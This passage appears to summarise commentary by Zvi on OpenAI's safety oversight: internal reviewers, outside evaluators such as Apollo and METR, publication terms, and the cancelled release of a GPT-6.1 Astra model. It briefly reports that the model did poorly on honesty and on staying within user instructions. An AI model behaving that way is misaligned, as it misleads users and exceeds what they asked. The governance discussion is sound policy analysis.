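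These are substantial checks, but the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI. Boeing employees likewise reviewed the 787's battery for the FAA, and they missed its critical assumption. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on honesty and on staying within the user's instructions, but that is only modest evidence about whether it would hold back a dangerous model that customers wanted. Zvi notes that Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users.

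OpenAI has brought in four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says that it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's own managers still hold the vetoes over a training run.
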